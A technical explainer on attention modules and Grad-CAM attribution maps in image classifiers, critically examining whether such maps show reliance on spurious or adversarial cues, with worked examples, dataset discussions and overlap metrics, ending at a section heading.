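# Auditing attention modules in image classifiers for spurious and adversarial cues

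## Attention modules, attribution maps and the cues they may follow

An attention module is a small learned part of an image classifier. It computes a set of weights from an internal representation of the image and multiplies the representation by them, which strengthens some parts relative to others before they reach the later layers. Engineers add these modules to convolutional neural networks mainly because they improve accuracy with little extra computation. The weights also have an appealing interpretation as a guide to which parts of the image the classifier relies on. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each attention weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

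Saying that a classifier "looks at" a region of an image means that its output depends more on the contents of that region than on the rest of the image. If attention weights revealed this dependence, a developer who feared that a bird classifier had learned to recognise lakes instead of ducks could check simply by plotting the weights over a few photographs. Whether the weights do reveal it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how a given module computes them.

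### Feature maps

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter returns a number at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. These numbers form a feature map, an array $F$ with $C$ channels (one per filter), height $H$ and width $W$. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to object parts or textures.

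The grid of positions in a convolutional network gets coarser with depth. In VGG, a standard network of the mid-2010s, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 × 14 positions in the last convolutional layers. Each position corresponds to a square of about 16 × 16 pixels, but its value depends on a much larger patch of the image. Both facts limit how precisely a 14 × 14 map stretched over a photograph can locate a cue.

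Channel attention multiplies each channel by a single weight, which is the same at every position. Spatial attention multiplies each position by a single weight, which is the same for every channel.

### Squeeze-and-excitation and CBAM

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. It computes channel attention only. The "squeeze" averages each channel over all positions and leaves one number per channel:

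$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_c(i,j)$$

The "excitation" turns these $C$ averages into $C$ weights:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)$$

Here $W_1$ is a learned matrix that reduces the $C$ numbers to $C/r$ (with $r$ usually 16), ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to $C$ numbers. The sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, maps each one to a weight between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies each channel by its weight, $\tilde F_c = s_c F_c$. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that several channels could receive a high weight at once.

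The averaging step discards all information about position, so an SE block can emphasize one place over another only indirectly, through the channels. If the weight of a beak-detecting channel goes up, the activations become stronger at the positions where that channel fires.

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, kept this scheme, changed the pooling and added a spatial step. CBAM stands for Convolutional Block Attention Module. Its channel step feeds two summaries of each channel, the average and the maximum over positions, through the same two matrices and adds the results:

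$$M_c(F) = \sigma\big(W_1\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0 F_{avg}) + W_1\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0 F_{max})\big), \qquad F' = M_c(F)\otimes F$$

The spatial step then works on the rescaled map $F'$. At each position it takes the average and the maximum over the channels, which yields two flat maps. A convolution $f^{7\times7}$ with a learned 7 × 7 filter merges them into one, and a sigmoid makes weights of the result:

$$M_s(F') = \sigma\big(f^{7\times7}([F'_{avg};F'_{max}])\big), \qquad F'' = M_s(F')\otimes F'$$

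Woo and colleagues insert the module into every block of the network. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has sixteen blocks, so with CBAM it contains sixteen sets of spatial weights at several resolutions. A figure presented as the attention of such a network shows one of these sets, a combination of them, or something else, as described below.

### A worked example

A feature map on a 2 × 2 grid might have two channels, one that responds to a bird's head and one that responds to water.

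| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The averages are 1 for the bird channel and 2 for the water channel; the maxima are 4 and 3. Let the shared network have one hidden unit, with $W_0 = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $W_1 = (2, -2)^T$. The averages give $0.5\cdot1 - 0.5\cdot2 = -0.5$, which ReLU sets to zero. The maxima give $0.5\cdot4 - 0.5\cdot3 = 0.5$, and $W_1$ turns this into $(1, -1)$. After the sigmoid, the channel weights are 0.73 for the bird and 0.27 for the water. These weights reduce the value at the bird's head from 4 to 2.92 and the water values from 1 and 3 to 0.27 and 0.81.

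A 7 × 7 filter makes little sense on a 2 × 2 grid, so let the spatial step simply add the average and the maximum at each position:

| Position | Average | Maximum | Sum | Spatial weight | Bird, final | Water, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.60 | 2.92 | 4.52 | 0.99 | 2.89 | 0.27 |
| Top right | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Bottom left | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.62 |
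| Bottom right | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.62 |

The module has increased the bird's peak relative to the water's, from a third higher to more than four times as high. But the water's two strongest positions keep 77 percent of the value they had before the spatial step, and later layers can scale them up again.

Reversing the signs in $W_1$ to give $(-2, 2)^T$ swaps the channel weights, moves the largest spatial weight (0.96) to the bottom row, and changes the final peaks to 2.11 for water and 0.95 for the bird. The design and the image are unchanged, and nothing in the formulas favours birds over water. Training determines the signs, and the only criterion in ordinary training is whether the classifier gets the training labels right.

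### Other ways to compute the weights

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ECA-Net*, objected to the shrinking step in SE because it breaks the direct link between a channel and its weight. Their Efficient Channel Attention (ECA) replaces the two matrices with a one-dimensional filter of width $k$ that slides along the list of channel averages, $s = \sigma(\mathrm{Conv1D}_k(z))$, so each weight depends on $k$ neighbouring channels. The width is the odd number nearest to $(\log_2 C + 1)/2$, which is 5 for 256 channels. ECA adds 80 parameters to a ResNet-50 that has 24.37 million.

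In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in which each channel's weight was the sigmoid of its own average, with no learned parameters in the module. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, rose from 75.20 percent without the module to 76.00 percent. The full SE block reached 76.71 percent. A fixed rule that gives more weight to channels with higher averages therefore produced about half of the gain from SE. This makes a rise in accuracy poor evidence that a module has learned which contents of an image matter.

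Yang, Zhang and colleagues went further in that direction with *SimAM* (2021), which also adds no parameters but gives every channel at every position a weight of its own. They derive the weight from an energy function inspired by neuroscience, and the solution is short. With $\mu$ and $v$ for the mean and variance of a channel over its positions, $x$ for the value at one position and $\lambda$ for a small constant, the weight is

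$$\sigma\left(\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{4(v+\lambda)} + \frac12\right)$$

A value far from its channel's mean gets a high weight. The difference from the mean is squared, so unusually low values get as much weight as unusually high ones. In the example's bird channel, the weight is 0.74 at the head and 0.64 everywhere else.

Soft spatial attention takes another route. It replaces the feature map by a weighted average over positions. In the version that Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, built, the network first computes a vector $g$ that describes the whole image. It then scores the local feature vector $\ell_i$ at each position $i$ for compatibility with $g$, for instance by the dot product $c_i = \langle \ell_i, g\rangle$, and normalises the scores:

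$$a_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\,\ell_i$$

The last layer receives only $g_a$. The softmax normalisation forces the weights to sum to one, so raising the weight at one position lowers the weights at the others. Applied to the four sums from the worked example (4.52, 0.40, 1.21, 1.21), a softmax gives the top-left position 92 percent of the total weight and the others between 1 and 3 percent each, whereas CBAM's sigmoid turned the same sums into 0.99, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.77. A sharp bright spot on a plotted map may therefore be due more to the normalisation than to anything the network has learned.

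Transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in vision, rely on self-attention. The network cuts the image into $n$ patches and represents each by a vector, the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices produce queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$, and the layer outputs, in the notation of Hafiz, Parah and Bhat (2021), in *Attention mechanisms and deep learning for machine vision*,

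$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

where $d_q$ is the length of a query. Each patch thus becomes a weighted average of all patches. The weights form an $n \times n$ table, and the original transformer computed eight such tables in parallel in every layer, one per "head". To get one number per patch, as a heatmap requires, someone has to choose a layer and a way of combining the rows and heads.

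### Attribution maps

All the numbers described so far are attention weights, which the network computes and uses to classify an image. A researcher computes an attribution map afterwards, for a trained network and one class, to estimate how much each position contributed to that class's score. The network need not contain an attention module.

The method that recurs most in work on attention modules is Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It starts from the feature map of a late convolutional layer, with channels $A^k$, and from the score $y^c$ that the network gives to class $c$ before the final softmax. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of the score with respect to every entry of the feature map, in other words how much the score would rise if that entry rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all positions $i = 1, \dots, Z$, which gives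 one importance number per channel, and then adds up the channels in proportion:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only positions that contribute positively to the class score, since negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps sometimes spread beyond the object without it. The resulting map has the resolution of the layer (14 × 14 in VGG), and software enlarges it to cover the image. The map is an estimate because the weights $\alpha_k^c$ come from a linear approximation of the rest of the network around this one image, and the averaging discards any difference between positions in how much a channel matters.

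The toy example shows that the two kinds of map can disagree. In the table above, the spatial weights peak on the bird's head. If the last layer computes the score for "waterbird" as the average of the water channel alone, the gradient is zero for the bird channel and 1/4 at every position for the water channel. Grad-CAM then yields 0.07 at the top left, 0.04 at the top right and 0.16 at each bottom position. In this example, the attribution map fits the decision because it peaks on the water, while the attention weights peak on the bird.

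The literature uses "attention map" for both the weights computed by an attention module and the heatmaps produced by attribution methods. Woo and colleagues use it for the weights $M_c$ and $M_s$. Selvaraju and colleagues use it when describing a test for comparing heatmaps like their own. Jetley and colleagues apply it to both, though they distinguish "post hoc network analysis" from trainable attention. A reader who sees "attention map" in a caption therefore has to find the formula behind the picture to know what it shows.

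### Spurious cues and the Waterbirds dataset

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where people will use the classifier. A core feature is part of what the label means and stays predictive when the setting changes. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its images show birds cut out of photographs in CUB-200-2011, a collection that covers 200 species, and pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds have water behind them, and 95 percent of the landbirds have land.

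The bird's shape and plumage are core features here, and the background is the spurious cue. The bird's outline marks the task-relevant region, the part of the image with the evidence the classifier should use. The dataset is convenient for audits because it includes this outline, so a researcher can compare any map with it.

Average accuracy hides the problem. A classifier that ignores the bird and reports only the background gets 95 percent of images right if the test set has the same mix as the training set. Worst-group accuracy exposes it. The evaluator splits the test images into groups $g$ by label and background, four in this case, and takes the lowest accuracy of any group:

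$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big(\hat y = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one. For the background classifier the value is zero, since it gets every waterbird on land wrong, and every landbird on water too. The measure needs no map of any kind, but it does need someone to have thought of the cue and labelled it.

### Adversarial perturbations

An image can also mislead a classifier because someone computed a change to it for that purpose. An adversarial perturbation is such a change, small enough that a person would hardly notice it. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014. With $L$ for the classifier's loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$,

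$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. PGD usually finds more errors than FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy, the share of perturbed images that a classifier still gets right, is therefore meaningful only for a stated attack and perturbation size.

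An attention module might help against such attacks by suppressing irrelevant regions of the image, which would leave an attacker less to work with. Jetley and colleagues adapted this idea from earlier work that gained some robustness by masking the feature dimensions most open to attack. That work held that networks are easy to fool because they rely on spurious features.

### What the founding papers claimed

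Woo and colleagues wrote that their module, CBAM, "induces the network to focus on target object properly". One of the two kinds of support they offered was accuracy. On ImageNet, CBAM lowered the top-1 error of ResNet-50 from 24.56 to 22.66 percent, compared with 23.14 percent for SE. But their own breakdown of that gain fits the claim poorly, because channel attention alone lowered the error to 22.80 percent, and the spatial step, the only part of CBAM that can select a location directly, contributed the remaining 0.14 points.

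The other evidence was a set of Grad-CAM maps, which are attribution maps, not the module's own weights. One figure compares maps for the plain network and its SE and CBAM versions on sixteen validation images, and Woo and colleagues observe that the CBAM maps cover the object better. They present the link between better coverage and the gain in accuracy as a conjecture. For the version published in the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision proceedings, they added a user study. They picked 50 images that both the plain and the CBAM network classified correctly, cut out the regions with high Grad-CAM values, and asked 25 people which region seemed more class-discriminative. Of the 1,250 votes, 667 were for CBAM, 288 were for the plain network, and 295 were for a tie.

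This is decent evidence that the CBAM regions look better to people, but weak evidence about what the network depends on. The respondents saw the correct label and judged which region suited it, and a region can suit the label perfectly while the network relies on something else. Woo and colleagues did not measure overlap with annotated masks or test whether the module's weights affect the decision. Later work still repeated the claim. For example, *Studying the Effects of Self Attention for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) opens with Grad-CAM maps of a single skin-cancer image and concludes that CBAM lets the network "focus fully on the important mole region".

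Jetley and colleagues claimed that their learned maps "neatly highlight the regions of interest while suppressing background clutter". Their evidence was better in one respect, since they plotted the weights that the network applies. They also turned the maps into binary masks and compared them with hand-drawn masks of airplanes, cars and horses, using the Jaccard score, which is the area that the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Their three-level network, trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, scored 48, 61 and 41 percent for the three classes. Class activation mapping, an older attribution method, scored 10, 20 and 30 percent. Classical saliency methods, which involve no classifier, did better than the network on airplanes and horses.

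"Suppressing clutter" also describes some layers better than others. In the paper's example of a climber, the classifier uses attention maps from three layers. The lowest map appears to highlight the rocky mountain, the middle one the harness and equipment, and only the highest the person.

For robustness they trained a plain VGG and a version with attention at two levels on CUB-200-2011, attacked both with FGSM, and counted how often the predicted label changed:

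| Perturbation size ($L_\infty$ norm) | Plain VGG, labels changed (%) | VGG with attention, labels changed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.8 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 76.0 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 89.9 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 94.9 | 95.3 | +0.4 |
| 16 | 96.5 | 97.6 | +1.1 |

Jetley and colleagues report "improved robustness" in their abstract, but the phrase in their introduction, "limited resistance" at low and moderate noise, is more accurate. Even at the smallest perturbation, more than half of the predictions changed, and from size 8 upwards the network with attention did slightly worse than the one without. Any advantage is also hard to attribute to the suppression of clutter, because the bird photographs had been cropped to the annotated bounding boxes, which removed most of the background before either network received the image. Jetley and colleagues did not attack the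 three-level network that had high overlap scores on cars and airplanes, so their results cannot link good overlap to resistance. FGSM is also a mild test because it takes only a single step, and later researchers have tested attention modules with stronger attacks.

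## What an audit of attention must show

Proponents of CBAM and similar modules usually start from a heat map that lies on the object and conclude that the classifier relies on the object. That inference needs six premises. An imagined bird classifier can show how each premise could fail, but measuring how often they fail in real networks requires experiments.

### Six premises

1. *The map correctly reports the module's weights or the decision.* Suppose a channel has the value 4 at a duck's head and 1 at the water, and the class score depends on that channel only at the water. Grad-CAM gives the channel the same importance everywhere, so the map peaks on the head.

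2. *The weights change the decision.* A module gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the lake 0.6. Its developer replaces both with 0.75, and every prediction stays the same.

3. *A position in the feature map stands for the same place in the image.* The value at a position over the duck's breast depends on a patch of the photograph that also takes in some of the lake. If a channel responds to the lake at that position, the map lies on the duck while the decision depends on the water.

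4. *The region holds only relevant cues.* Ornithologists have put leg rings on most of the waterbirds in the training photographs and on few of the landbirds, and the classifier has learned to detect rings. Every ring lies inside a bird's outline. A map cannot expose this, because it conveys location and leaves out shape, colour and texture, a limit that Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, concede for their own overlap score.

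5. *The audited images contain the cues that matter in use.* One of two cameras prints a logo in the corner of its pictures, and most of its pictures show waterbirds. The auditor gets cropped copies without the logo, and the maps lie on the birds. In use the logo is back, and the classifier follows it.

6. *Nobody has altered the map separately from the decision.* A supplier who expects an audit retrains the network until its heat maps cover the bird, while its predictions still follow the lake.

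A high overlap score shows only that the map lies on the object. If a premise fails, the map no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Similarly, a map that lies on the lake does not prove that the classifier uses the lake, because premises 1 and 3 can fail there too.

How many premises an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor who uses an attribution map only to find out what the classifier relies on does not need premise 2. Attributing that reliance to the attention module requires premise 2 and a comparison with the same network without the module, because that network may rely on the duck just as much.

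### What makes a region task-relevant

The inference also assumes that somebody can correctly mark the task-relevant region. A region is task-relevant if it contains evidence that is part of what the label means and stays predictive wherever people will use the classifier. Both conditions depend on the application, so a mask that is right for one application can be wrong for another.

Calling an attribute spurious whenever it could disappear without changing the label is simpler, but it would make most of an object spurious, because few single parts are necessary for recognising it. Singla and Feizi (2021) first used this definition in *Salient ImageNet*, where they asked crowd workers to sort visual features of ImageNet classes into core and spurious. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi then switched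 to asking whether the attribute is part of the object's definition.

They also give a formal version. With $L$ for the label, $C$ for the core features and $S$ for the spurious ones,

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Someone who knows the core features learns nothing more about the label from the spurious ones. Singla and Feizi call this account incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors. In practice, a photograph may also show the core features poorly. Suppose a blurred bird is equally likely to be a waterbird or a landbird. If 95 percent of waterbirds and 5 percent of landbirds have water behind them, as in the Waterbirds training set, seeing water raises the probability of a waterbird from 50 to 95 percent. At a site where both kinds appear by water equally often, the probability stays at 50 percent.

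Water behind a duck is also a cue that real classifiers use. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 percent of the images that Singla and Feizi used for the ImageNet class "drake". Moderate noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. By their definition, the network depends on the wrong region. This may never matter to someone sorting holiday photographs, but a farmer counting ducks in a dry yard would notice the errors at once. If a survey counts only birds that are using a lake, the water is part of what the label means, and a mask that covers only the bird is too small.

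How much a classifier may rely on context, such as the snow under skis, depends on its use. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) ranked ski images by the strength of their spurious cues, and a standard ResNet-50 did worse on the images with little snow and few skiers. That could be acceptable for a resort tagging its own photographs, but not for a rental shop that photographs returned skis on a counter. The input may not even contain the labelled object, because the standard centre crop removes some objects in Hard ImageNet entirely but keeps their labels.

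Whether a feature is relevant to the class is therefore a separate question from whether relying on it is harmful. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) points out that people use context too, and calls a spurious feature harmful when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class, as when a classifier reports a hummingbird in a picture of an empty bird feeder. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes cases where core features misled the classifier and spurious features corrected the mistake, and warns that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences. An auditor who finds that an attention map highlights the snow still has to check whether the classifier would label an empty slope "ski".

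A ruler beside a skin lesion is hard to audit because the same pixels can carry both a relevant and an irrelevant cue. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured markers and black frames among the artifacts in a widely used public archive of skin images, and warns that they can cause false correlations. If doctors measure mainly the lesions that worry them, a classifier can use the presence of a ruler to predict melanoma without using the lesion's appearance. But the ruler's scale also gives the size of the lesion, which dermatologists do consider, so high attention on the ruler doesn't show which cue the classifier used.

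The effect of a spurious cue also depends on the diagnostic question. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings in its data. It cites earlier work in which such markings led a network to mistake benign moles for melanomas, but argues that they were probably less of a problem for its own task because every lesion in the data needed excision. This rules out false alarms over benign moles, but surgeons may still mark thick melanomas differently from thin ones, a risk the paper acknowledges.

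A mask may leave out useful evidence even for blond hair, which looks like the easiest case because the hair is the relevant region by definition. In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with the label "not male", and a classifier may use the eyes, nose and mouth as well as the hair, as Serianni and colleagues note. Those features are related to hair colour only through gender. The eyebrows are less clear-cut, because they may be the best evidence in the picture when the person wears a hat, and a mask of the hair would count them as background.

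### Predictive but brittle features

A classifier can also depend on patterns that stay inside the right region and predict the label on new images, but that no person would recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns explain much of the success of adversarial perturbations. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

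$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. An attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

A change of setting can make a spurious cue fail, even without an attacker. The numbers below are invented, except for the 0.9 and the 0 for water. Those two follow from bird and background matching 95 percent of the time in training and 50 percent afterwards, with equally common classes.

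| Cue | Correlation in training images | After shuffling the backgrounds | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Water in the background | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Faint pixel pattern in the plumage | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

An image classifier can identify a waterbird from its bill, the water behind it, or a pixel pattern on the bird. Ordinary training favors the water and the pattern over the bill. Comparing the attention map with a mask of the bird can reveal reliance on the water, but not on the pattern, which lies inside the mask. Worst-group accuracy also misses the pattern, because the pattern works equally well on every background.

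To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues randomly assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a new target class. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the images look ordinary but mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on these images still classified 63.3 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

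The perturbations might have added faint traces of features that people recognise, and a reply by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment is less open to that objection because it changes the labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be relabelled as cats. A classifier that relied on the features people can see would then give wrong answers on the test set, but accuracy was still 43.7 percent.

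This experiment is strong evidence that brittle features carry real information about the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the result, also concludes that overfitting cannot explain them. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the experiment does not show that these features remain predictive in a different setting, and some may be spurious as well as brittle. Brittle features also do not account for every attack, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons.

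Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is slightly too strong for heat maps. A map that marks a bird's plumage could be faithful about the location, but it would be a mistake to assume that the classifier uses what a person sees there.

### Two recent applications

Two recent papers add CBAM to a classifier and present Grad-CAM maps, but neither tests what the module contributed. Tabassum and Ahamed (2025), in *CBAM Integrated Attention Driven Model For Betel Leaf Diseases Classification*, trained a small network with a CBAM module after each of its four convolutional blocks. It sorts photographs of betel leaves into healthy leaves, leaf rot and leaf spot. Its test accuracy was 95.58 percent, compared with 93.52 for ResNet-50, 91.95 for DenseNet201 and 88.42 for VGG16.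 They report no run of their network without CBAM, so its two-point lead over ResNet-50 could come from size, depth or any of the many other differences between the two networks.

One paper states that Grad-CAM "guarantees that the model's predictions match visual symptoms". Its own results contradict this, since the network classified 31 test images of leaf spot as healthy.

The accuracy figure may also be inflated by overlap between the training and test sets. The 10,185 images come from 2,037 photographs, which the makers of the dataset flipped, rotated and recoloured. Tabassum and Ahamed split the altered images, stratified by disease class, into 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. With five versions of each photograph and a random split within each class, about 99.8 percent of the test images would have had at least one other version of the same photograph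 in the training set ($1 - 0.2^4$). A network that had memorised individual leaves, or the ground behind them, could do well on this test.

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, are more careful about what their maps prove. They placed one CBAM module after the last convolutional layer of InceptionResNetV2, a large pretrained network, and classified brain scans as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The model reached 96.73 percent accuracy on 2,414 test images. They acknowledge that scans of the same patient may appear in both training and test sets, because the dataset has no patient identifiers, and that plausible maps do not establish faithfulness or rule out spurious correlations. Yet they say the module's spatial attention suppresses "background and skull structures", and they leave the comparison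 with and without CBAM to future work.

Their maps could not have shown this suppression anyway. Gupta and Monga compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, whose output is the module's input. The map therefore combines the channels as they were before the module acted, with one number per channel. Let $m_k$ be the module's channel weights and $s_i$ its spatial weights. In the simplest case, average pooling and one linear layer with coefficients $w_k$ follow the module. If the attention weights count as constants, the score and Grad-CAM's channel importances are

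$$y = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k m_k \sum_i s_i A_i^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{w_k m_k\,\bar s}{Z}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average spatial weight. That average scales every channel by the same factor, which changes the brightness of the map and nothing else. A module that favoured the tumour and one that favoured the skull would produce the same picture if their channel weights and average spatial weights matched. A real gradient also includes the effect of the activations on the attention weights, but Grad-CAM still reduces it to one number per channel.

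The pituitary class illustrates premise 4. The network recognised all 626 test images of pituitary tumours, and its maps centre on the base of the brain, where the pituitary gland also sits in healthy people. A classifier that had only learned to recognise scans through that region could produce the same maps. Gupta and Monga propose measuring overlap with radiologists' annotations as a further check, but this would not show whether the network detects the tumour or the region, because the tumour and the gland are in the same place. Accuracy on healthy scans through that region would be more informative.

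## Measuring overlap between a map and the task-relevant region

An overlap score measures how closely a map coincides with an annotated mask. An auditor can compute it for every test image, which avoids a weakness of most papers on attention modules, which show a few selected images for the reader to judge by eye. The score still needs interpretation, because different formulas give high scores for different things, and all of them are valid only if a position in the map corresponds to the same place in the photograph.

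### The common scores

Let $M_i \ge 0$ be the value of a map at position $i$, and let $R$ be the set of positions inside the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for the Jaccard score that Jetley and colleagues used. The auditor picks a threshold $t$ and compares the set $B$ of positions where $M_i \ge t$ with the mask:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}$$

The pointing game ignores everything except the peak of the map. An image counts as a hit if the peak lies inside the mask, and the score is the percentage of hits. The share of mass needs no threshold and uses the whole map:

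$$s = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that could also compare two heatmaps with each other, which IoU and the pointing game cannot do unless one of the maps is binary. Their Attention-IoU first divides each map by its own sum, so that its values add up to one. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two normalised maps,

$$\mathcal{B}(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i\,Q_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

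The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The *mask score* compares the Grad-CAM map $P$ for a label with the mask $Q$, shrunk to the map's grid, and averages the result over the test images. The *heatmap score* compares the Grad-CAM maps for two labels of the same image, such as "blond hair" and "male". If the heatmap score is high, the classifier may be using the same evidence for both labels.

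Suppose an image has four cells and a bird fills the top-left one. A map puts 70 percent of its mass on the bird and 10 percent on each of the other cells. The numerator of Attention-IoU is $0.7\cdot1 = 0.7$. The averages of map and mask are 0.85 at the top left and 0.05 elsewhere, and their squares add up to 0.73, so the score is $0.7/0.73 \approx 0.96$. Here is how this map and four others do on each score:

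| Mass in each cell, bird's cell first (%) | Pointing game | Share of mass | IoU, threshold at half the peak | IoU, best threshold | Attention-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | hit | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 28, 24, 24, 24 | hit | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | tie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 30, 40, 15, 15 | miss | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10, 70, 10, 10 | miss | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

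The almost flat map in the second row gets a perfect IoU if the auditor can choose the threshold after seeing the mask, because then only the order of the values matters. Attention-IoU gives 0.63 to a map that peaks beside the bird and has less than a third of its mass on the bird. That is only slightly above the 0.57 it gives to a completely flat map, which doesn't favor any location.

### What a score has to beat

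The score of a flat map depends only on how much of the image the object covers. Let the object cover $k$ of $n$ cells. The flat map has the value $1/n$ everywhere, and the normalised mask has the value $1/k$ on the object, so the numerator is $k\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac1k = \frac1n$. Expanding the square in the denominator gives

$$\frac14\left(\frac1n + \frac2n + \frac1k\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathcal{B} = \frac{4}{3 + n/k}$$

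This baseline is 0.17 for an object that covers 5 percent of the image, 0.57 for 25 percent, and 0.80 for half. A mask score of 0.6 is therefore excellent for a small object but below the baseline for one that covers half the image. The baseline is simpler for share of mass, IoU and the pointing game, where a flat map or a random point scores about $k/n$.

Serianni and colleagues describe Attention-IoU as size-invariant and prove this when both maps grow by the same factor. But a flat map doesn't grow with the object, so anyone comparing mask scores between, say, hair and mouths should first work out the baseline for each.

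The formula also penalises narrow maps. If all the mass falls on one cell of an object that covers $k$ cells, the score is $4/(3+k)$. On a 7 × 7 grid with a bird that covers 12 cells, a map concentrated in one cell on the bird's bill would score 0.27, while a flat map would score 0.56. The share of mass on the bird would be 1.00 for the first map and 0.24 for the second. The bill is a legitimate cue for identifying birds, but an auditor who looked only at Attention-IoU might reject a classifier that relies on it. Reporting the share of mass as well takes no extra work and would catch this.

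### Waterbirds

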